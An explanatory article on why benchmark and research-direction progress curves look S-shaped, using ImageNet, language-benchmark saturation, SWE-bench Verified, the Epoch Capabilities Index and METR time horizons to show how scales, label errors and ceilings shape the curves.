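# S-shaped progress curves in research directions and benchmarks

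## What a progress curve shows and why its shape matters

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so people can use it to compare systems, including systems from different years. The best scores on a benchmark, plotted over the years, often form a stretched S that climbs slowly, then steeply, then hardly at all. A research direction, which is a line of work that keeps one approach or question fixed while people vary the details, can follow the same course. Its results may come quickly for a while and then slow down.

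The flat part of the curve matters to anyone deciding where to spend the next year of work. That decision should depend on the marginal return, which is what the next unit of effort gains, and this can differ greatly from the average gain so far. A direction may have little progress left despite a strong record, or be about to advance quickly despite a poor one. Experienced researchers estimate the marginal return by intuition. Some groups now train AI models to judge which research will succeed. It is an open question whether such a model could tell a steep stretch from a flat one before the outcome is known, and the answer depends first on what the curve measures.

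### What the record curve plots, and against what

A record curve plots the best score anyone has reached so far against time or effort. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) draws it as a line through the record-setting results, with the other results as dots underneath. The line never falls, and failed attempts don't change it, so a flat stretch could mean that attempts failed or that nobody tried.

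Plotting only the best result so far also flattens the line, even if later attempts are no worse than early ones. Suppose a hundred attempts differ only by luck. The tenth has a one-in-ten chance of setting a record, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. On average, about three of the first ten attempts set records, but only about two of the next ninety do.

The effect is easy to see in research agents, AI systems that propose and run experiments on their own. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected these agents' progress curves from 13 public sources and described them as staircases, with long flat stretches and rare jumps. Depending on the source, the horizontal axis measures hours, dollars, iterations or generations of an evolutionary search. For one agent, it measures the position within the finished run, which nobody knows until the run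 ends.

Whether a curve looks flat can depend on what the horizontal axis measures. Calendar time is the easiest to plot, but progress over time reflects both how productive the work is and how much of it people do. For example, the density of computer chips has doubled at a regular pace (Moore's law), so it forms a nearly straight line when plotted against time on a logarithmic vertical scale. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, calculate that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the horizontal axis shows researcher effort instead of time, the same curve flattens.

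The algebra behind this comes from the study of production costs. For many technologies, the unit cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. If x is the logarithm of cumulative production and y the logarithm of cost, the change in y is ω times the change in x, where ω is a fixed negative number. If production grows at a constant rate, so that x rises by the same amount r every year, then y changes by ωr every year and cost falls exponentially with time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that while this steady growth lasts, the data cannot show whether cost depends on cumulative production or on time. Growth was roughly steady for most of the 51 products and technologies they studied. If cumulative production drives cost and growth stops being steady, a plot of y against time bends,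 while a plot of y against x stays straight.

Computing power is often plotted on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the computing needed for the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains this with an example from two OpenAI models. On a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, scores rose from 32% for o1 to 88% for o3 within months, but the higher-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much computing as o1 at its low setting. A chart of these scores against time would show the jump but not the increase in computing.

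Plotting progress against hours of work also has a weakness, because the axis counts every hour as equal effort even though some contain less research than others. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, gains came early and typically stopped after about nine hours. The agents kept running after that, but a disproportionate share of the later computing went to retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments.

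### The logistic curve

The usual mathematical model of an S-shaped record is the logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give its equation as

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the score and y' is the speed at which it rises. L is the limit, which the score approaches but never passes. The growth rate, k, sets how fast the score rises at the start, when y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The bracket is the share of L that remains, and growth slows to a halt as this share shrinks towards zero. The curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down at the inflection point. On a logistic curve this point is at exactly half the limit, because the product of y and (1 − y/L) is largest there.

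Take L = 100 and k = 1, and read the score at equal steps of two time units:

| Time | Score | Gain from the step | Speed at that moment (points per time unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 50 | 38 | 25 |
| 6 | 88 | 38 | 11 |
| 8 | 98 | 10 | 2 |

The average gain per step stays high long after the gain from each new step has become small. At a score of 88, the three steps so far have added 86 points, or about 29 each, but the next step adds 10 and the one after that less than 2.

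A second difficulty with the speed column is that the score rises equally fast at 12 and at 88, but the next step adds 38 points from 12 and 10 from 88. Current speed alone is therefore not enough to determine the position on the curve, meaning how much of the attainable gain people have already made and how much the next unit of effort would add. That also requires knowing the limit, and Sandberg and colleagues show that early data contain very little information about it.

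Research need not follow this equation. It fits a process in which progress speeds up further progress until something runs short. A research direction could work this way, with early results attracting people and tools while the easy improvements get used up. The gains are symmetric (10, 38, 38, 10) because the logistic formula is symmetric. Other S-curves slow down more gradually or more abruptly than they sped up.

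### Why a judge trained on steep years would overrate flat ones

A learned judge is a model trained on past outcomes to predict which research ideas or directions will succeed. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one on citation counts. Given the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, it predicts which has more citations. A similar judge could be trained on benchmark gains.

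Suppose someone trains such a judge on the direction in the table, using only the scores from 12 to 88. Both steps in the training data gained 38 points. If the judge can recognise the direction but not its position on the curve, its best prediction for another step is also 38. At a score of 88 the true gain is 10, so the prediction is almost four times too high and would put the next score at 126 out of 100. At 98 the prediction is more than twenty times too high. A judge trained only on the slow first step would make the opposite error, predicting a gain of 10 points when the true gain was 38.

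This is arithmetic about an idealised curve and is not based on an experiment with a real judge. Giving the judge the latest scores would help, but it would also have to learn what usually follows a shrinking gain, and training data that stop in the steep years contain no shrinking gains. Other directions that have already flattened could provide examples. Citations add a delay because they take years to accumulate, so a judge trained on them learns the state of a direction some years earlier.

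### Four explanations of a flat curve

Even a judge that recognised a flat stretch would need to know its cause, because the marginal return depends on that cause. Ott and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a record stops rising. In technological stagnation, nobody finds a better method. In stagnation of research intensity, people lose interest in the benchmark. In saturation, the score has reached the benchmark's ceiling. The judge would also have to consider the power law, under which the record never stops rising but each gain takes more effort than the last.

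A progress curve can flatten because scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score it allows. The ceiling is often below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the test items, a system that answers everything correctly scores 97%. Systems at the ceiling may still be improving in ways the test cannot measure. The bottom of the scale can also mislead, since guessing earns 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers.

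People rarely know where the ceiling is. Ott and colleagues express each gain as a share of the distance between the first and last reported records, so every curve ends at 100% of its own range, even if progress is still under way. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. They call a benchmark saturated only when the top systems are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the top systems are indistinguishable but may still be far from the ceiling, they call it stagnation, so a cluster of systems at 40% doesn't show that the task has been solved.

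**The direction has run out of large gains.** In this case, higher scores on the benchmark are still possible, but the current approach can no longer improve much. This is narrower than what Ott and colleagues call technological stagnation, because a different approach may still do well on the same test. In a small example from *PrimeScientist* (2026), two research agents studied whether language models express consistent values across contexts. One agent's best score levelled off at about 0.73, while the other's kept rising to about 0.89, so 0.73 was not the highest score possible on the task. Each agent made only one search, so chance may account for part of the gap.

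A plateau may reflect a single run rather than the limit of the approach. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent on the same task several times and found that the runs often levelled off at very different scores, with gaps that persisted after considerable further computing. Each run seems to have settled into one set of related ideas. A single flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a direction is exhausted, and several independent attempts that level off at the same score would be stronger evidence.

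**The effort has stopped growing, or has shrunk.** Imagine a benchmark for transcribing medieval handwriting. Forty groups each submit five entries a year, and every twenty entries raise the record by one point. The record climbs ten points a year, from 40 to 70 in three years. Then all but two of the groups leave for a more fashionable subject. The remaining ten entries a year raise the record by half a point, and four years later it stands at 72. Plotted against time, the record looks like a textbook S-curve nearing its limit, and a judge that saw only dates and scores would dismiss the subject. But the record rises in a straight line with the number of entries, and the groups that left could have gone on gaining ten points a year for some time.

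**The returns follow a power law.** In a power law, each tenfold increase in input multiplies the output by the same factor. If every tenfold increase in effort halves the error rate, and one unit of effort leaves an error of 40%, then ten units leave 20% and a hundred leave 10%. The first 20 points of improvement take 9 more units and the next 10 points take 90, so the gain per unit falls by a factor of 20. On a linear effort axis, the curve soon looks as flat as one at its ceiling. Another tenfold increase, to a thousand units, would distinguish the two, because it would lower the error to 5% under the power law but have no effect at a true ceiling.

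The explanations can also combine. METR, which tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the horizon as a power law in computing power and better algorithms, where improving the algorithms also depends on computing power for experiments. In this model, the horizon grows exponentially only because computing power does, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the horizon's. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The forecast depends on the assumption that computing power, rather than the supply of human or artificial researchers, limits progress in algorithms. If AI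 systems could speed up their own development without more computing power, the two growth rates would no longer be linked in this way. The evidence for the power law is modest. In two families of language models, the relation was roughly straight on logarithmic axes over about a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, with some levelling at the top.

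## What benchmark records show, from ImageNet to language models

### The ImageNet contest, 2010 to 2017

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people have sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 its makers held a yearly contest on part of it, and the winning results form one of the best-known record curves in AI. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Every team trained its system on the same 1.2 million images and tested it on images whose labels the organisers withheld. Each test image had one of 1,000 possible labels. Because a photograph may show several objects, a system could name five categories per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matched the label.

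The table lists the lowest error in each contest year, excluding entries that used extra training images. The results up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. Those for 2015 and 2017 come from the winners' papers, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017). The 2016 figure comes from ImageNet's official results.

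| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous error | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 15 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% | 33 |
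| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% | 44 |

The first two winners used hand-designed image features, such as summaries of edges and textures, and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, was a deep neural network with 60 million parameters that learned its features directly from the pixels. The runner-up in 2012 still used the older methods and had an error of 26.2%. The XRCE team, which had won with 25.8% the year before, had 27.1%. Without AlexNet, the record would not have improved in 2012, and people looking at the curve might have concluded that image recognition was levelling off at about one mistake in four.

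That comparison is rough because the organisers changed some of the 1,000 categories before the 2011 contest and again before the 2012 one. The dataset stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, while the winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%. Part of that fall may come from extra effort, since more teams entered and, from 2013, almost all of them used the same kind of network as AlexNet. The first three contests drew 21 teams in total, the 2013 contest drew 24 and the 2014 contest drew 36.

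Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated how well people do at the task. One annotator practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample, and nearly half of those mistakes came from not thinking of the right category. The widely quoted human error of about 5% is therefore the score of one well-practised person. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports a median error of 19% among five untrained people. AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, estimates that AI systems took over 14 years to reach the untrained level, in 2012, and only three more to pass the trained one.

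In February 2015, *Batch Normalization* reported an error of 4.82% and mentioned a slightly earlier result of 4.94% from another group, so the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is wrong to credit ResNet with being first below 5%. Progress continued past the human score, and by 2017 the record error was less than half the better annotator's. Many of that annotator's mistakes were on dog breeds, monkeys and other look-alike categories, where a system trained on a million images has an obvious advantage.

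### The same record on three scales

The contest record looks like a typical S-curve when error is measured in percentage points. The error fell slowly at first, then by 22 points in four years, and then by just over one point in the last two years.

On a logarithmic scale, halving the error from 20% to 10% counts as much as halving it from 4% to 2%. From 2010 to 2017 the error fell by a factor of 12.5, an average cut of 30% a year, or one halving roughly every 23 months. Most of the late flattening disappears on this scale. Progress in the last two years was about half as fast as in the four years before them, with cuts averaging 21% a year instead of 39%, whereas in percentage points it was about one-eighth as fast. The remaining slowdown covers only two contests, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

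The third scale is one over the error, or the number of images per mistake. The 2010 winner made one mistake in every three or four images, and the 2017 winner made one in every 44. This number rose by 0.3 in the first year, by 13 in 2015 and by 11 in 2017, so progress mostly speeds up on this scale.

All three are plots of the same eight numbers. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, uses the same scales to measure how surprising AlexNet was. The record error rate fell 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, then 9.4 points in 2012, which was nearly four years' progress at the earlier rate. One year's progress was expected, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend in raw error. It was four years ahead on the logarithmic scale and six on the inverse scale. AI Impacts treats the shape of the trend before AlexNet as ambiguous because there had been only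 two earlier contests.

AI Impacts prefers the second and third scales, reasoning that going from 50% wrong to 49% is probably easier than halving an error of 2%. That seems right for most purposes. Someone who has to correct every mistake by hand has a quarter less work when the error drops from 2.99% to 2.25%, though accuracy has risen by less than a point. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, behave almost like the logarithm of the error once mistakes are rare. A learned judge trained on raw accuracy would have rated the years after 2015 as nearly worthless, while one trained on proportional cuts in error would have rated 2017 close to an average year.

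### Wrong labels as a ceiling

This record ended in 2017 because the organisers retired the classification contest. Researchers kept using ImageNet, mostly reporting top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure that gives a system one guess per image, on the validation set of 50,000 images with public labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) call this still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. AlexNet scores 56.5%. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested, in a study discussed below, scored 82.9%, and the more recent EVA-02 scores about 91%.

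How close 91% is to the highest achievable score depends on the quality of the labels. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators recheck all 50,000 images, with suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. In addition, 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one category, and the original label names only one of them, which is not strictly an error.

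These figures allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. Excluding the images that fit no category leaves 48,114, and about 8.6% of those have a wrong label. A system that named only objects in the picture could therefore match the original labels on at most 91.4% of these images. EVA-02 matches them on 91.3%, so it seems to have reached the ceiling.

But EVA-02 reached its score partly by matching wrong labels. On images whose original label is right, it names a valid object about 97% of the time, which can account for at most about 42,570 matches. Its overall score amounts to about 43,940. The other 1,370 or so must be images on which it gave the same wrong answer as the label, and they make up a third of all the wrong labels in the set. This is probably because the training images contain similar mistakes, which the model has learned. A system that has learned a benchmark's errors can therefore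 score above the ceiling that wrong labels would otherwise set, while still making real mistakes.

The relabelling also changes comparisons between models. General-purpose models that handle both text and images gain five to six points on the new labels, while EVA-02 gains only 0.05, so its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shrinks from about 19 points to about 14. Some of this change comes from more forgiving scoring, because the new labels accept any valid object in a picture.

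An earlier relabelling had already raised doubts about the later ImageNet results. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) found that gains on the original labels no longer predicted gains on the corrected labels as well as they once had, though the link was still significant. Predictions from the newest models of the time matched the corrected labels better than the original labels did.

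Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is, because people disagree about what counts as a wrong label. Guo (2026) compared the 2020 and 2026 relabellings in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong when judged by the 2026 labels, excluding images on which the annotators were unsure, and 15.7% are wrong when judged by the 2020 labels. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on 5 of 1,500 test images. They found these while inspecting mistakes under a scoring rule that allowed five guesses, so they had much less reason to notice a doubtful label.

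Guo's main result concerns the images that models still get wrong near the top of the curve. Among images that one widely used network gets wrong, 28% have a wrong label. Among the 1,892 images that all of 66 different classifiers get wrong, 61% have a wrong label, not counting a few undecided cases. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the errors one would hope to find there. On a benchmark in this state, the score gained from additional work has little to do with the ability gained.

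When scores on a benchmark level off, researchers often build a harder one from the items that current systems fail. This collects mislabeled items along with hard ones. In ImageNet-Hard, which was built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. The problem is avoidable. ImageNet-A also started from images that a network misclassified, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects, and Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

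### A fresh test set

Some of the recorded progress might also consist of adjustments to particular test images, because researchers spent years trying many versions of their systems on the same images and keeping the ones that scored best. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving the same instructions to the people who checked the labels.

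Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Under top-5 scoring, the best model fell six points, to roughly the level of the contest winners five years earlier.

If the cause were adjustment to the old images, later models should have suffered most, because more rounds of tuning lie behind them. A point gained on the old set would then bring less than a point on the new one, and in the extreme case nothing. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Across the models they tested, the two scores lie close to a straight line:

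new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A ten-point gain on the old set thus came with a gain of about eleven points on the new one, and the models stayed in nearly the same order. The slope was even steeper, 1.69, on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Recht and colleagues favour the explanation that the new images are slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original one.

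The choice of scale matters here too. Between AlexNet and the best model, error fell by a factor of 2.5 on the old set, from 43.5% to 17.1%, and by a factor of 2.0 on the new set, from 56.0% to 27.8%. Proportionally, then, the new set showed somewhat less progress. The stable ranking is better evidence that the gains were real, because it doesn't depend on how the gap between two scores is measured. The level of a score is much less reliable, since a slight change in how people pick the photographs can move it by as much as several years of research.

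### A thousand record curves

ImageNet is a single, unusually popular benchmark. Ott and colleagues surveyed record curves across image and language processing, using results from the public repository Papers With Code. They kept the 1,079 curves, from 654 benchmarks, that had at least five entries over at least a year, and used an algorithm to group them by shape.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
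| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then nearly flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

None of these shapes is a complete S, but each could be part of one. If the record starts late, an S-curve looks like an early rise that soon flattens. If the record stops early, it looks like a flat stretch with a burst at the end, and if the record covers only the middle, it looks like steady growth. The survey therefore does not show how many benchmarks follow an S-curve. But more than a fifth of the curves were flat before their largest gains, so a flat stretch is weak evidence of a limit. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth, with data that run several years past the end of the contest.

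Gaps in the data probably distort these shares. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimate that the repository contains only about a third of all record-setting results. A missing record makes a flat stretch look longer and the next jump look larger, so some of the bursts may be several smaller steps. The survey also mostly left out benchmarks that people tried once or twice and abandoned, which are the clearest cases of records that stop because people stop working on them. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks in the repository had results from three or more points in time.

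### How many language benchmarks are saturated

For language models, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks, most of which they took from the reports that developers publish with new models and from highly cited papers. To measure how well a benchmark still separates the top systems, they compute an index from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

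SE is the standard error of the gap, an estimate of how large a difference chance alone might produce:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m ]

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of test items, where the usual formula uses the number itself. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the very large ones would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is large.

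Suppose the best system scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. With 10,000 test items, m is 100 and SE is 4.2 points. R is 4/4.2, or about 0.94, and S is 0.41, which Akhtar and colleagues class as moderate. With the same scores but only 400 items, m is 20, SE is 9.5 points, R is 0.42 and S is 0.84, which they class as high.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. However, the formula doesn't measure how far scores are from the ceiling, so the index is also high for what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. In their conference slides, they cite the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example, where systems were bunched together until a new approach separated them. The 29 benchmarks may include others like it.

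The square root also has a large effect. With the ordinary standard error, the four-point gap in the example would be more than nine standard errors on 10,000 items, and S would be almost zero. Even on 400 items, S would be only 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues recomputed the index with full test sizes, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same class. The index is therefore reasonably good for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster, but the claim that about half are saturated depends much more on the choice of formula.

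The 2016 ImageNet contest is a good test of what a high saturation index implies. The five best teams had error rates between 2.99% and 3.26% on 100,000 test images. The index is very high, at 0.96, if it is calculated with the square root of the number of images, but practically zero if it is calculated with the full number. A year later the record error fell by a quarter, so the benchmark could still measure progress even after the top teams had clustered around 97% accuracy.

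Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties associated with saturation, and age was one of them. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant by itself, but age was among the most consistent predictors in a model that combined all the properties. The high share among the youngest benchmarks means that many stop separating the top systems within two years.

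Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of this relation is built into the index, as the example of 92% and 88% shows, because more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower S, even if the scores are identical. The relation therefore does not show that large benchmarks are harder to exhaust. A larger test is still useful to benchmark designers because it can detect smaller differences.

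Keeping the test items secret seemed to make no difference to saturation. Benchmark designers often hope it will, because systems cannot train on questions their developers have never seen. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone is not enough, and suggest that long exposure to a fixed type of question leads developers to optimise for it anyway. This is plausible, but they compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true share among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so the comparison cannot rule out a large protective effect.

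Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with known quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked test items, were more saturated, but they were about 20 months older on average, so age may explain the difference.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, measures whether AI systems can fix real problems in open-source software, counting a fix as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Akhtar and colleagues use it to show that faults in the evaluation can cause a plateau. They cite an analysis by OpenAI of tasks that systems often failed. Many of these tasks had tests that rejected working solutions, either by accepting only one way of writing the fix or by checking for things beyond the task. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether the software projects had been in a model's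 training data. In February 2026 the company said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026).

The two faults affect the score in opposite directions. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 programming tasks, 10 have tests that reject any correct fix except the one the original programmers wrote. A system that solves every task in its own way scores 90, and no improvement in its programming will raise that. A weaker system can solve only 80 of the 90 sound tasks, but it remembers the original fixes from its training data for all 10 faulty tasks and for 5 of the sound ones it could not solve, so it scores 95. The record would rise from 90 to 95 even though the new system is worse at programming. As with EVA-02 and the wrong labels, a score above what the faults should allow suggests that the system has learned the benchmark's answer key.

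## Why a score with a ceiling flattens even when ability keeps rising

Even with a perfect answer key, benchmark scores would flatten as systems approached 100%. The score counts correct answers, so a system that improves at a constant pace eventually has few items left to get right.

### How item difficulty bends the curve

Suppose each test item has a difficulty, each AI system has an ability on the same scale, and a system solves exactly the items whose difficulty is below its ability. Its score is then the share of items below that level, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of the difficulties. When ability rises a little, the score rises by the share of items the system can newly solve. Even if ability rises steadily, the score therefore climbs quickly through difficulty levels with many items and slowly through levels with few.

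Now suppose most items are of middling difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard ones. If the difficulties follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the logistic one, a system of ability a scores

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

where a = 0 is the ability needed to solve half the items. Solving for a gives ln(score / (1 − score)), the log-odds of a right answer. Each unit of ability therefore multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by e, or about 2.7. The table follows a system whose ability rises by exactly one unit a year.

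| Year | Ability (log-odds) | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | – |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, although growth in ability never slows. The scores follow a logistic curve, as they would if the research direction were slowing because its easy improvements had run out. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether progress is slowing or the score is nearing its ceiling. A learned judge could correctly predict a gain of 3 points for the sixth year and still be wrong to conclude that the direction had little room left for improvement.

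The shape of the curve depends on the mix of item difficulties. If the difficulties are evenly spread, the score rises in a straight line and stops abruptly at 100%. If half the items are easy, half are very hard and none lie in between, the score levels off at 50%, well below the test's ceiling, and climbs again once ability reaches the hard half.

Converting the scores in the table to log-odds removes the bend. Going from 88% to 98% is a gain of about two units, the same as going from 27% to 73%. The conversion is exact only if the difficulties follow the logistic distribution, and the overall scores are not enough to confirm that they do.

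### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark measures ability over only a few units before its items run out. To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI keeps up to date. It uses the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

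C is an AI model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark. D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a model with C equal to D scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as C passes D. The more a benchmark's items vary in difficulty, the shallower its slope.

Models that have taken more than one test link the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the older one has a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 73% on the older test, so its capability is 1. Model Q scores 95%, so its capability is 3. Q also scores 27% on the newer test, which means its capability is one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 4. Model R takes only the newer test and scores 73%, so its capability is 5. R is therefore four units above P, although they have never taken the same test. On the older test, R would score about 99%, only 4 points more than Q, compared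 with a 46-point lead on the newer test.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, so each benchmark must share several models with the others. Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, which left 179 models and 1,324 scores. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

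The calculation uses neither release dates nor computing power. Even so, the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Many of the individual benchmarks saturated over the same period.

Epoch AI now fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Before fitting, it rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest achievable score counts as 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors. With a ceiling of 57%, a raw score of 45% becomes 45/57, or 79%, which raises the log-odds by 1.5.

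### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is another measure without a fixed upper limit, and its unit is easier to picture. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. AI models then attempt each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for a model's chance of success:

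P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, a model with a horizon of four hours completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time and 16-hour tasks 20% of the time.

This is the equation behind Epoch's index, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains, is that METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people instead of inferring it from the AI results. The horizon is therefore measured in minutes or hours, but it is only meaningful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to log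 h, so exponential growth in the horizon means a steady rise in ability.

The two measures agree fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' data, a linear fit to capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in its index, so the current versions of the two measures are no longer fully independent.

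### Faster progress while benchmarks flattened

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

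Epoch fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a separate line for all other models. A third could be either one line or two lines that meet at a break. The other five were a line with a logarithmic speed-up, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

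A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch compared the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve did best.

The curve with separate lines for reasoning models predicted best overall on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the index rises 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best other models.

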